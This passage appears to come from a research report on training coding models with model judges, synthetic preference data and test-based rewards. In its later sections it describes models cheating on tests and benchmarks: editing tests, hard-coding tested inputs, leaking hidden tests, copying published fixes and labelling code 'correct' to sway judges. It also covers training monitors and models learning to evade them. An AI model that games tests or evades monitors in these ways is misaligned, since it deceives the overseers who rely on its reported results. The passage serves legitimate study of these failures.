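Liu and colleagues trained their small judges with a method called CodeFavor. It uses a large model to build pairs of programs in which one ought to be better, instead of asking the model which of two existing answers is better. The judges are then trained on these pairs, which come from two sources.

The first, Commit-Instruct, starts from commits, the changes that developers save to a project along with a short message. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reads the code before and after each change and explains the difference. It discards changes that look trivial or whose purpose is unclear. For the rest, it rewrites both versions to make the change clearer, writes a request that either version could answer, and names the criterion on which the later version is better. Of 22,469 Python commits, 20,641 (91.9%) became preference pairs.

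The second source, Critic-Evol, needs no human code. A weaker model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a request. The 70-billion-parameter model reviews the answer and, if it finds a serious fault, names the relevant criterion and writes a better version. The draft and the revision make a pair, with the revision as the preferred answer. Liu and colleagues ran this on 50,661 requests, and the larger model revised 82.1% of the drafts, which gave 41,595 pairs.

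For the file-opening request, the draft might contain the flawed path check. The critic might identify the problem with /safedir_old, name security as the criterion and write a version that compares whole directory names. If it overlooked the symbolic links, the label would still be right, because the revision is better than the draft even though it isn't safe. But if the critic mistook a working program for a faulty one and broke it while revising it, the label would be wrong. Critic-Evol wouldn't detect the error because it doesn't run either program.

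Liu and colleagues included each pair in both orders, so that the judge couldn't learn to favour a position. They also removed the comments from the Critic-Evol programs. They trained two kinds of judge, one that outputs only the letter A or B and one that writes its reasoning first. To make the final judges, they trained one model on each dataset and averaged the two models' parameters.

The training raised the average accuracy of four small models on correctness, efficiency and security by 9.3% to 28.8% relative to their starting scores. Gemma-2-9B gained the most, rising from 60.1% to 77.4%, but mostly because it learned to give a clear verdict. Before training, it gave no clear verdict on about 95% of the security pairs and received half a point for each. Its security score rose from 52.7% to 96.6%, while its correctness score rose only from 52.4% to 57.0%.

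The criterion in the prompt matters too. When Liu and colleagues left it blank, one trained judge's security score fell from 95.2% to 82.6%, and another's fell from 91.8% to 73.9%. Paul and colleagues found a smaller effect in their 8-billion-parameter reward model. Training it without criteria lowered its average accuracy from 89.8% to 87.9%, and a prompt that listed all five criteria at once reached only 88.2%.

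The savings are enormous. The table applies Liu and colleagues' relative costs to the minimum-wage figure of $6.1 million given earlier.

| Judge | Cost of a million pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers | $6.1 million | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | $61,000 | 82.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | $1,700 | 76.1% |
| CodeFavor judge (12 billion parameters) | $51 | 76.9% |

These 2024 costs cover running the judges, but not building or training them. At $51 per million, a laboratory could label every cell of the grid described earlier, including the 100 libraries. But the average scores make the models look better than they are. The CodeFavor judge in the table scored 58.0% on correctness, and its lead over the developers comes mainly from security, where the developers called most pairs equal.

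### Have judges caught up with developers?

Llama-3.1-405B judged correctness best among the models Liu and colleagues tested in 2024, choosing the right program 68.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for developers. The best model scored higher than developers on efficiency (81.2% against 74.9%) and security (99.5% against 59.7%).

Judges of correctness have improved a lot since then. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers based on programming contest problems. In each pair, one answer passed all the tests and the other failed at least one. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 82.0% of the time when comparing solutions, 84.9% when comparing repairs to faulty code, and 79.5% when comparing proposed tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 65.8% on Liu and colleagues' correctness pairs, but a later version scored only 58.3% on the solutions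 here. These pairs are therefore probably harder, which would make the progress larger than the rise from 68.9% to 82.0% suggests.

The improvement came mainly from models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Qwen3-8B, a small model of this kind, scored 71.2% when judging solutions, while 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically as judges scored between 57% and 60%.

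Jiang and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same pairs, so we don't know whether the gap with developers has closed. The 84.9% for developers came from easier problems with no strict time limit. Wen and colleagues' students, who judged single programs under a time limit, were wrong at least 31% of the time. Contest problems suit reasoning models and tire people, so the best model judges of 2025 may well have matched hurried programmers on this kind of task, but that wouldn't show how they compare with a developer who knows the project.

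The models' lead on security looks less certain than it did in 2024. Paul and colleagues tested more than 50 reward models on pairs that included real security fixes from GitHub. Athene-RM-70B, the best existing model overall, scored 78.3% on security and 67.1% on speed, and many others scored close to chance on speed. CodePrefBench instead used GPT-4o's repairs of known patterns, which probably made the better program easier for a model to recognise. The two results are not directly comparable, because reward models score each answer separately, while Liu and colleagues' judges saw both answers at once.

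Models judge two solutions much better when they see them together. When Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to score each solution separately from 1 to 5, it gave both the same score in 46.9% of pairs, ranked them correctly in 45.5% and incorrectly in 7.6%. Poor separate scoring is a problem for reinforcement learning, which usually needs a score for every attempt. A reward model that outputs a decimal number rarely produces ties, which may be why Paul and colleagues found that such models did better than those that write their scores as text. Their 32-billion-parameter model reached 91.8% on the benchmark they built.

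All of these tests have a right answer, but *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could predict which answer developers had chosen in real use. It used about 500 choices from each of three settings, which were code completion, edits to existing code, and chat. The 13 judges included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The best scores were 68.1% for completions, 56.1% for edits and 67.4% for chat, even after excluding pairs on which a judge's choice changed when the order of the answers changed.

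Human annotators matched the original developers' choices 83.3%, 66.7% and 70.0% of the time, but on only 30 examples per setting. The true rate behind the 70.0% could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%, so only the lead on completions is convincing. Some of the judges' "errors" may also be good judgements, since the developers' choices about completions were the quick votes from Copilot Arena.

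When model judges and developers disagreed about chat responses, the judges favoured longer explanations, while developers favoured shorter ones with more detail specific to their problem. In completions, the judges gave more weight than developers did to logical soundness and less to clarity. A policy trained on these judges' labels would probably explain too much, even if its code were correct.

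### Changing the verdict without changing the program

When a model compares two answers, its verdict can depend on which one it reads first. Jiang and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and found that a judge's accuracy could differ by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. For the judge with the largest gap, at least 14% of verdicts must have depended on the order alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet consistently favoured the second answer, while Qwen3-32B favoured the first when comparing solutions and the second when comparing repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was affected least.

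Mittal and colleagues had GPT-5 compare pairs of responses in both orders. Its scores imply that it changed its choice between the two orders, or gave no valid one, on about 14% of completions, 24% of edits and 17% of chat answers. A developer can handle this order bias fairly easily by asking for each verdict twice, once in each order, and discarding pairs where the verdicts disagree. This doubles the cost of judging and loses some of the hardest pairs.

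Biases that come from the answer itself are harder to remove. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions to contest problems in each of five programming languages. They changed the code without changing what it did, then asked six models whether each program was correct.

The simplest change was to add a comment at the top that read "correct code". This raised the share of correct C++ programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted from 65.2% to 81.8%, and the share of wrong ones from 20.7% to 36.5%. Its overall accuracy hardly changed (72.3% before and 72.7% after), so an accuracy test would not have shown that the judge now accepted far more wrong programs.

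A policy in training could exploit this. If it earns a reward of 1 whenever the judge accepts a program, adding the comment raises its average reward by about 0.16, whether or not the program works. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the ratio of commented to uncommented versions by exp(0.16/0.1), or about five. The policy would learn to label its code as correct, and the resulting rise in reward would look like an improvement in the code.

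Replacing variable names with strings of 24 random letters also made Claude 3.5 Sonnet accept more wrong programs in all the languages reported, perhaps because the code looked more sophisticated. Comments that described a different task made the judges accept fewer programs, and GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. A human reviewer would also object to a misleading comment, but the judges were asked whether the program worked. Asking the judges to write test cases before deciding did not remove the biases, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none was a reasoning model of the kind that did best in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

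The evidence conflicts on whether removing comments from code makes judges more accurate. Liu and colleagues' judges, which had learned from code without comments, became 6% to 10% less accurate on correctness when the test programs had them. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, removing comments lowered average accuracy slightly, from 70.3% to 69.3%, and showing the whole answer with its explanation raised it to 71.4%. Comments can help a judge that reasons carefully by showing what a program is meant to do, but they can also persuade a less careful judge. The comments in Jiang and colleagues' pairs came from models that were trying to solve the problem. The result may not hold for a policy that has trained against a judge for thousands of steps, because that training rewards comments that persuade the judge.

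A model's verdict on code also depends on how its prompt is worded. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) kept the programs the same and added cues to the prompt, such as appeals to authority or distracting material. Cues raised accuracy when they favoured the right answer and lowered it when they favoured the wrong one, sometimes by enough to change which model came out ahead. The largest fall in accuracy for a GPT-based judge, from 77.5% to 62.5%, came when it compared tests with a distraction in the prompt. One general-purpose Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format only 44% of the time.

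### When the judge is a relative

A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) cites work by Spiliopoulou and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to models from their own family. It also cites evidence that judges are inconsistent across human languages, so a judge that handles English comments well may be less reliable on Korean or Polish ones.

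If one model labels the training data and a related model grades the trained model's output, the grade can rise because the trained model has picked up tendencies the other two share. Dawei Li and colleagues named this problem preference leakage in 2025. The labeller and the grader may be the same model, one may have learned from the other, or they may belong to the same model family.

The scores from CodeUltraFeedback look very much like leakage, because the small model gained more under each judge when that judge had supplied the training data. Training on GPT-4's worked answers raised the model's score by 1.12 points when GPT-4 was the judge and by 0.37 when GPT-3.5 was. Training on GPT-3.5's preference labels raised it by 1.33 points under GPT-3.5 and by 0.36 under GPT-4.

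But GPT-4 may simply have rewarded better programs, which would explain half of this pattern. It was the judge that could recognise working code, and the worked answers also produced the largest gain on HumanEval+. The gain from GPT-3.5's labels is harder to explain this way, since those labels barely made the model's programs more correct. A third judge, from a developer unconnected with either model, would help to distinguish between the explanations.

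Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when one model both drafts and criticises. They trained judges on Critic-Evol pairs from three combinations of models:

| Draft model | Critic | Drafts accepted unchanged | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 70B | 17.9% | 75.3% |
| 8B | 8B | 27.2% | 68.2% |
| 70B | 70B | 21.6% | 73.4% |

Using the same model to write and review code lowered final accuracy by 2.5% to 9.4%. The losses were in efficiency and security, and correctness hardly changed. Models accepted their own drafts more often, which Liu and colleagues link to models' known preference for their own output. However, differences in ability could also explain this, because the weaker 8-billion-parameter critic would miss more faults in anyone's code, and the 70-billion-parameter model writes better drafts, which deserve acceptance more often. Testing for self-preference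 would need two equally able critics, each reviewing its own drafts and the other's.

Jiang and colleagues' results offer a little evidence against the worry that a model can't detect its own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 90.5% of pairs when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written both programs, but on only 72.9% when Gemini had written them. The average for the 12 judges in this comparison fell by almost the same amount, from 79.5% to 62.1%, so Gemini's pairs were harder for the judges in general. This is probably because Gemini solved the easy problems every time, which left no wrong answers to pair.

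A stronger policy's mistakes are harder to judge, which is a problem for training. Jiang and colleagues also generated five attempts at each problem and counted a judge as successful only if it preferred a correct attempt to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 81.9% of the time when judging Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts and 42.5% of the time when judging its own.

### Noisy people and biased models

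A common rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels are consistent but biased. The difference matters because more labels reduce only the noise:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

Suppose two versions of a program are equally good, but one has a long explanation and the other a short one. Each version should be chosen half the time, but human labellers choose the long one 53% of the time and a model judge chooses it 60% of the time. If a team estimates the preference from n labels, each with a variance of about 0.25, the expected squared error with human labels is about 0.0009 + 0.25/n, which falls below 0.01 once the team has 28 labels. With the judge's labels, the error never falls below 0.01, however many the team buys.

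At 7.8 minutes each and $100 an hour, 28 human labels cost $364. The model judge could label seven million pairs for the same money and would still be wrong by 0.10. But those 28 human labels settle only one question about one kind of program, and a training set has to cover a very large number of kinds. With only one or two human labels for each kind, the noise in them can do more harm than the judge's bias. Whether human or model labels are the better purchase depends on how many distinctions the labels need to make and how biased the judge is on each.

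The rule of thumb is also only partly right about both people and model judges. People share blind spots, as the process-lookup programs showed. Model judges are not always consistent, since many change their verdict when the answers are reordered. Presenting the pairs in random order turns that bias into noise, which averages out. Randomising can't help with a "correct code" comment, because the comment moves with the answer.

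Several judges are better than one only if their biases differ. In Moon and colleagues' study, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all accepted wrong programs more often when the programs included a claim that they were correct, so a vote among the models would have had the same weakness. Human labellers can also share errors, as discussed earlier, but a laboratory can hire people with different training more easily than it can find strong models that learned from different data.

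### Training on model output again and again

A laboratory can repeat the process. It trains a policy on synthetic labels and worked answers, uses the new policy to write more of them, and trains the next policy on those. Even without a biased judge, something can get lost at each step. Suppose a useful but unusual way of writing a program appears in one of every 10,000 answers, and the next model learns only from 10,000 of those answers. The chance that none of them contains it is:

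(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model is not trained on examples of this way of writing the program, it may stop using it, and later models trained only on that model's output cannot learn it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in a 2024 Nature paper. They trained a series of small language models, each on text from the one before, and found that quality fell and rare material disappeared first. Quality fell much less when they kept a tenth of the original human text in each round.

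Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the usual experiment is unrealistic because it throws away the old data in every round. In practice, developers add new data to what they already have. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each new dataset replaces the last. If the datasets accumulate, the error after k rounds is at most this multiple of the error after the first:

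1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

After ten rounds this is 1.55, compared with 10 when the data are replaced, and it stays below 1.65 however many rounds follow. The paper's experiments with small language models showed the same contrast. These results are good evidence that synthetic data need not ruin later models. But keeping old human code doesn't remove errors in the synthetic data, and it can't supply examples for a library that came out last month.

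Preference data add another risk, because a judge selects answers as well as a model generating them. Suppose half of a policy's answers have long comments, and a judge prefers the commented answer 60% of the time when only one of the two has them. In each round, the policy writes pairs of answers, the judge picks a winner from each, and the next policy learns to imitate the winners. If p is the share with long comments, the next share is:

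p + 0.2 × p × (1 − p)

The share rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 74% after five and 89% after ten. Using more answers per round would not prevent this drift, because chance in sampling doesn't cause it. Keeping the original answers in the training set would slow it, because they still have the old mixture. Changing the judge between rounds might also help if the new judge had a different bias.

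There is little evidence about code, given the size of the risk. Liu and colleagues ran only one round, in which their small judges mostly matched or beat the 70-billion-parameter critic that had supplied their training pairs. Weyssow and colleagues' single round of DPO raised the labelling judge's scores but undid much of the earlier gain in correctness. At a much larger scale, Meta reported that training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own code did not help, and could make it worse, until the developers added feedback from running the programs.

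## How do tests replace labels, and what do they miss?

Tests can provide a reward without a labeller or a model judge because they run the program and check what it does. For the file-opening request, a developer might write four tests. The function must open an ordinary file in /safedir, and it must refuse a file in an unrelated directory, a file in /safedir_old, and a symbolic link that leads out of /safedir.

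The policy then writes, say, eight programs, and a computer runs the four tests on each. A program that passes all four gets a reward of 1, and any other program gets 0. Suppose two of the eight pass. A common training method compares each program with the rest of its group:

advantage = reward − average reward in the group

The average reward is 0.25, so the two successful programs get an advantage of +0.75 each and the other six get −0.25. Some versions also divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The signal doesn't distinguish between degrees of failure, so a program that fails only on the symbolic link gets the same −0.25 as one that doesn't run at all.

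If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When the policy solves a task with probability p, the chance of this happening in a group of n attempts is:

P(no signal) = pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If the policy solves a task 2% of the time, the chance that every attempt fails is 85% with 8 attempts and 27% with 64. This helps explain why buyers of training tasks want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task with no successes may be very hard or impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero is acceptable only if a person has solved the task blind.

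### Tests that the model writes itself

Somebody has to write the tests, and a model can do that too. In 2024 Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples about code for Llama 3. About a million of them came from this procedure:

1. The model reads a random snippet of existing code and writes a programming problem inspired by it, so that the problems cover unusual topics as well as common ones.
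2. It solves the problem, following general rules of good programming and explaining its reasoning in comments.
3. A parser and a linter (a tool that flags likely mistakes without running the code) check the solution.
4. The model writes tests, and the system runs them on the solution in an isolated container.
5. If anything fails, the model receives the error messages and revises either the solution or the tests.

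Only the conversations that ended with every check passing went into the training data. In about 20% of cases, the first solution was wrong and the model corrected it. Meta trained the model on these conversations and used the improved model to write the next batch. Meta therefore used the tests to select worked examples for the model to imitate, not to supply a reward for reinforcement learning.

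Meta added feedback from running code after its 405-billion-parameter model didn't improve when trained on its own code. The models with 8 and 70 billion parameters had improved a great deal on data from a larger, more capable model, but the largest one had no more capable model to learn from. Running the code gave it information that it didn't have when it wrote the program.

These tests can miss errors because one model writes both the program and the tests, and can change either to make them agree. A model that has never learned about symbolic links would leave them out of both the file-opening function and its tests. Meta acknowledged that its checks did not guarantee correctness.

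Running code also does little to check documentation and explanations. For these, and for some debugging examples, Meta had the model describe a real piece of code, recreate the code from the description alone, and judge how closely the result matched the original. This produced about 1.2 million more examples.

Meta also wanted to filter the code in ordinary chat answers, but this code is often only a fragment that can't run. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 score each answer, with one point for correctness and one for style, and at first kept only the answers with both points. Benchmark scores fell because the filter mostly removed answers to difficult requests, so Meta revised the answers to some of the hardest requests until they earned both points. People still compared answers for Llama 3, but only 6.9% of their comparisons were about code.

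### Turning software projects into training tasks

Newer systems often use tests that developers have already written. *The Verification Horizon*, from the team behind the Qwen models, describes one called SWE-Universe. SWE-Universe starts from a change on GitHub that is linked to a bug report or feature request, and separates the developer's fix from the developer's new tests. It returns the project to its state before the fix and builds a container to run the tests. The new tests must fail on the old code and pass after the fix. If they don't, an agent repairs the setup and tries again.

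This check shows that the tests can distinguish the old code from the developer's fix, but not that they match the written request. The Qwen team found tasks whose instructions were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions, and tests that required the developer's spelling mistakes in the output. They built a second agent to explore each project for such problems. Measured against human annotations, the agent had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) of 91 to 95 for judging whether an instruction was clear, and 75 to 81 for judging whether the tests matched the instruction.

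Bad tasks were especially common among those the model never solved, so a laboratory that assumes unsolved tasks are just hard will waste attempts on broken ones. Reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks raised an internal Qwen model's scores on two benchmarks of repository work, while its score on a third stayed about the same.

SWE-smith creates tasks by inserting bugs into working projects, so the correct fix is to reverse the inserted bug. Its developers trained SWE-agent-LM-32B on 5,016 attempts that had passed the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that this model solves 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports 33.2% for GPT-4o with the best openly available agent software of the time. Artificial bugs are evidently useful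 for training, but the two results come from different agent software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks.

### Wrong programs that pass

Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts at a task are correct and always pass, and that 3% of its wrong attempts also pass. Of 10,000 attempts, 500 are correct and earn the reward. Of the 9,500 wrong ones, 285 earn it too. So 285 of the 785 rewarded programs, or 36%, are wrong, even though the tests catch 97% of the faulty programs. In general, if c is the share of attempts that are correct and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass:

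wrong share of rewarded programs = (1 − c)f / [c + (1 − c)f]

| Attempts that are correct | 1% of wrong attempts pass | 3% pass | 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| 5% | 16% | 36% | 66% |
| 20% | 4% | 11% | 29% |
| 50% | 1% | 3% | 9% |

The same tests are therefore much less trustworthy on hard tasks than on easy ones, and laboratories need harder tasks as their models improve.

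A method like Meta's trains the model to imitate whatever passes the tests, so 36% of its training examples would be wrong. Reinforcement learning is less affected by wrong programs that pass. In this example, a correct program always receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives 0.03 on average, so training still favours correct programs overall.

False passes aren't spread evenly over wrong programs. If the developer forgets to test symbolic links, every program whose only flaw is mishandling them passes every time and gets the same reward as a safe one. The experiments described earlier, in which a model tolerated wrong test results on up to 20% of its groups, used random errors, whereas a missing test is more like a bug that every labeller overlooks.

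Rajan looked for wrong fixes among the SWE-smith attempts, all of which had passed their tests. For each of 873 tasks, a model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the reference fix. The two fixes behaved differently on at least one input in 60.7% of tasks, and on a case described in the bug report in 19.4%. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, since the order or format of the output may not matter. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the fixes to be wrong. When a second model also reviewed them, both judged 6.4% to be wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% to be wrong.

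The same procedure found a wrong share of 5.4% in R2E-Gym, another public training set, and a similar one found 2.3% in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. No person checked the verdicts, and the SWE-smith tasks came from 12 repositories not chosen at random. Still, these rates make the 3% in the example look realistic. If 40% of the original SWE-smith attempts were correct, a wrong share of 6.9% among the passing attempts would mean the tests passed about 5% of the wrong attempts.

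Some of the wrong fixes were serious. One removed a login service's checks for a secure connection and an approved signature method. Another made a syntax-highlighting library load only 400 of its 589 language definitions.

The number of wrong programs that pass the tests also depends on the model writing them. Rajan asked models to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. Both could see part of the reference fix, which a model in training could not. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. These figures count any difference in behaviour from the reference fix, so some of the patches may be acceptable alternatives. But the increase between models suggests that tests adequate for training one model can be too weak for the next.

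There is little direct evidence on how much damage weak tests do in training. Rajan cites one controlled experiment on short Python problems, in which leaky tests changed scores on new problems by only 0.20 points. Short problems leave less room for partial fixes than large projects do, so this result may not apply to large projects.

### Correct programs that fail

Tests can also be too strict. One task in SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes, concerns a setting called "copy" that the scikit-learn library ignored. The user who reported the bug asked whether this was intended. The test requires a warning in the exact words that the developers agreed on in a later discussion, so a model given only the bug report has almost no chance of passing.

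In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers judged each task separately, and OpenAI dropped the task if any one of them found a serious problem, a rule it thought probably removed too many tasks. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. It drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one. Its scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the gain did not come only from keeping easier tasks.

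Even this screening missed many bad tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with, this rate is weak evidence about the other 362. But the roughly 82 flawed tasks, each of which had already passed a review by three developers, make up 16% of the benchmark on their own.

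In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. In one case, a developer had fixed three bugs in a single change, and the task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

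Models can sometimes pass such tests because they have memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an edit_only parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed it recalled the parameter from a particular version of the Django library. Every model OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. An unfair test can therefore reward a model for having seen the developer's fix during earlier training.

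OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%).

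Some of these tasks have tests that are too lenient rather than too strict. The engineers' main complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark was that the tests covered too little and let incomplete fixes pass, whereas the agents gave this label to only 4.1%. Agents may be worse than people at noticing missing tests.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers were right and all the tasks they rejected for other reasons had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 75%. So models were passing some of the broken tasks, whether by lucky guesses, memory or cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

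These audits concern benchmarks, but training tasks come from the same kind of GitHub changes. A laboratory can't easily afford to have three developers review each of many thousands of training tasks. Rajan reports that the maintainers of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its tasks, about 50 minutes for each. Afterwards, Rajan still found ways to pass 23 of 100 sampled tasks without solving them.

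During training, a test that no correct program can pass usually only wastes computing time, because every attempt fails and there is no signal. It becomes harmful if a program can pass by cheating. That program is then the only one in its group with a positive advantage, so training reinforces only the cheating.

### Cheating on an impossible task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses impossible tasks to measure how often models cheat. It takes existing benchmarks and changes their tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. Models are told in the prompt to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any pass means the model cheated.

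Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each task. One changed a single expected result, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. On tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of those with a changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming problems with a changed result, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. In larger projects, a model has more files to change and more ways to pass.

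Many models edited the tests. Some programs checked for the tested input and returned the expected answer only for that input. Others counted how often a function had been called and returned a different result on the second call, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests when given contradictory ones, while GPT-5 and o3 used all of these methods.

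These were 2025 models, and early in 2026 Barber and Denain wrote that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year, though their interviewees still considered it a top concern. The improvement did not extend to every later model. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model included code designed to reveal the hidden tests in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

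METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

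METR doesn't regard any of these estimates as robust. Judging the model only by whether tests passed would have given it a time horizon more than 20 times as long as METR's standard method does.

Cheating during training is more serious than cheating on a benchmark, because training makes whatever earned the reward more common. The Qwen team reviewed one of its models' attempts at training tasks, 60.0% of which passed. The model retrieved a published solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those passed. When it tampered with the tests, 47.3% of attempts passed. Tampering attempts may have passed less often because the team had already blocked several known shortcuts, but a model may also tamper more often when a task is hard.

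*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports the same thing. Agents repairing software projects downloaded the corrected file from the original project and copied the fix. The resulting program may be correct, but the reward teaches the model to search for existing fixes, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

A model that learns to game tests may also behave undesirably in other tasks. Rajan cites evidence that reward hacking learned in real coding environments generalises to this kind of broader misalignment.

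### Which countermeasures work?

The easiest countermeasure to cheating is a clearer prompt. Zhong and colleagues compared two prompts. The plain one told the model to implement the function without modifying the tests, and the stricter one told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the instructions. In a separate experiment, they let the model end the task by asking for human help in a short message. The table gives cheating rates on the contradictory tests.

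| Change | Kind of task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | Software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | Software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for help | Software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for help | Software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to ask for help had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. All of these figures come from finished models, and a model rewarded for cheating throughout training might learn to ignore the prompt.

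Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to check their work. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them and restored most of the lost performance, but it didn't stop programs that recognise particular inputs. Hiding the tests also doesn't protect against a model that finds the published fix.

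Model developers can remove some opportunities to cheat before training starts. The Qwen team deletes any project history later than the pull request that submitted the fix, and cuts off internet access for tasks that don't need it. The *MiMo-V2.6* team also prepares its environments to prevent leaks, screens them by trying to cheat, and checks attempts throughout training. But the Qwen team found that its model discovered new shortcuts as it improved.

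So the team added a monitor to the training of one Qwen model. It records the commands, files and websites that the model uses in each attempt, and looks for patterns such as opening the original developer's change on GitHub. A match reduces the reward. At intervals, a reviewing agent reads recent attempts to find new tricks and adds them to the list. *The Verification Horizon* gives these averages over three benchmarks:

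| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. Without the monitor, about 42% of the model's passes involved suspicious behaviour, and monitoring replaced most of these shortcuts with what looks like honest work. Tests alone would show only that monitoring made the model worse by nearly eight points.

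The 60.5% figure is weak evidence of honest work because the monitor used to train the model also decided which passes were clean. Training against a monitor rewards a model for avoiding detection as well as for avoiding cheating, and Rajan cites studies in which models learned to evade their monitors. The figure would be more convincing if a monitor not used in training, or a human review of a sample, confirmed it. Cheating is also harder to detect in realistic work. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% in software projects.

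METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI could see and report it. If a future model showed much less cheating, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide it. Partly for that reason, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train on the contents of the model's reasoning, since such training would reward the model for concealing its plans.

Better tests address the problem more directly, but models often write bad ones. When Rajan asked a model for tests that would block known cheats, 61.9% of those that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix, so they would have penalised correct programs. Running a new test was more reliable than asking a model judge whether it worked. Of the 92 tests the judge approved, Rajan could determine the effect of 61 by running them, and only 31 of those worked.

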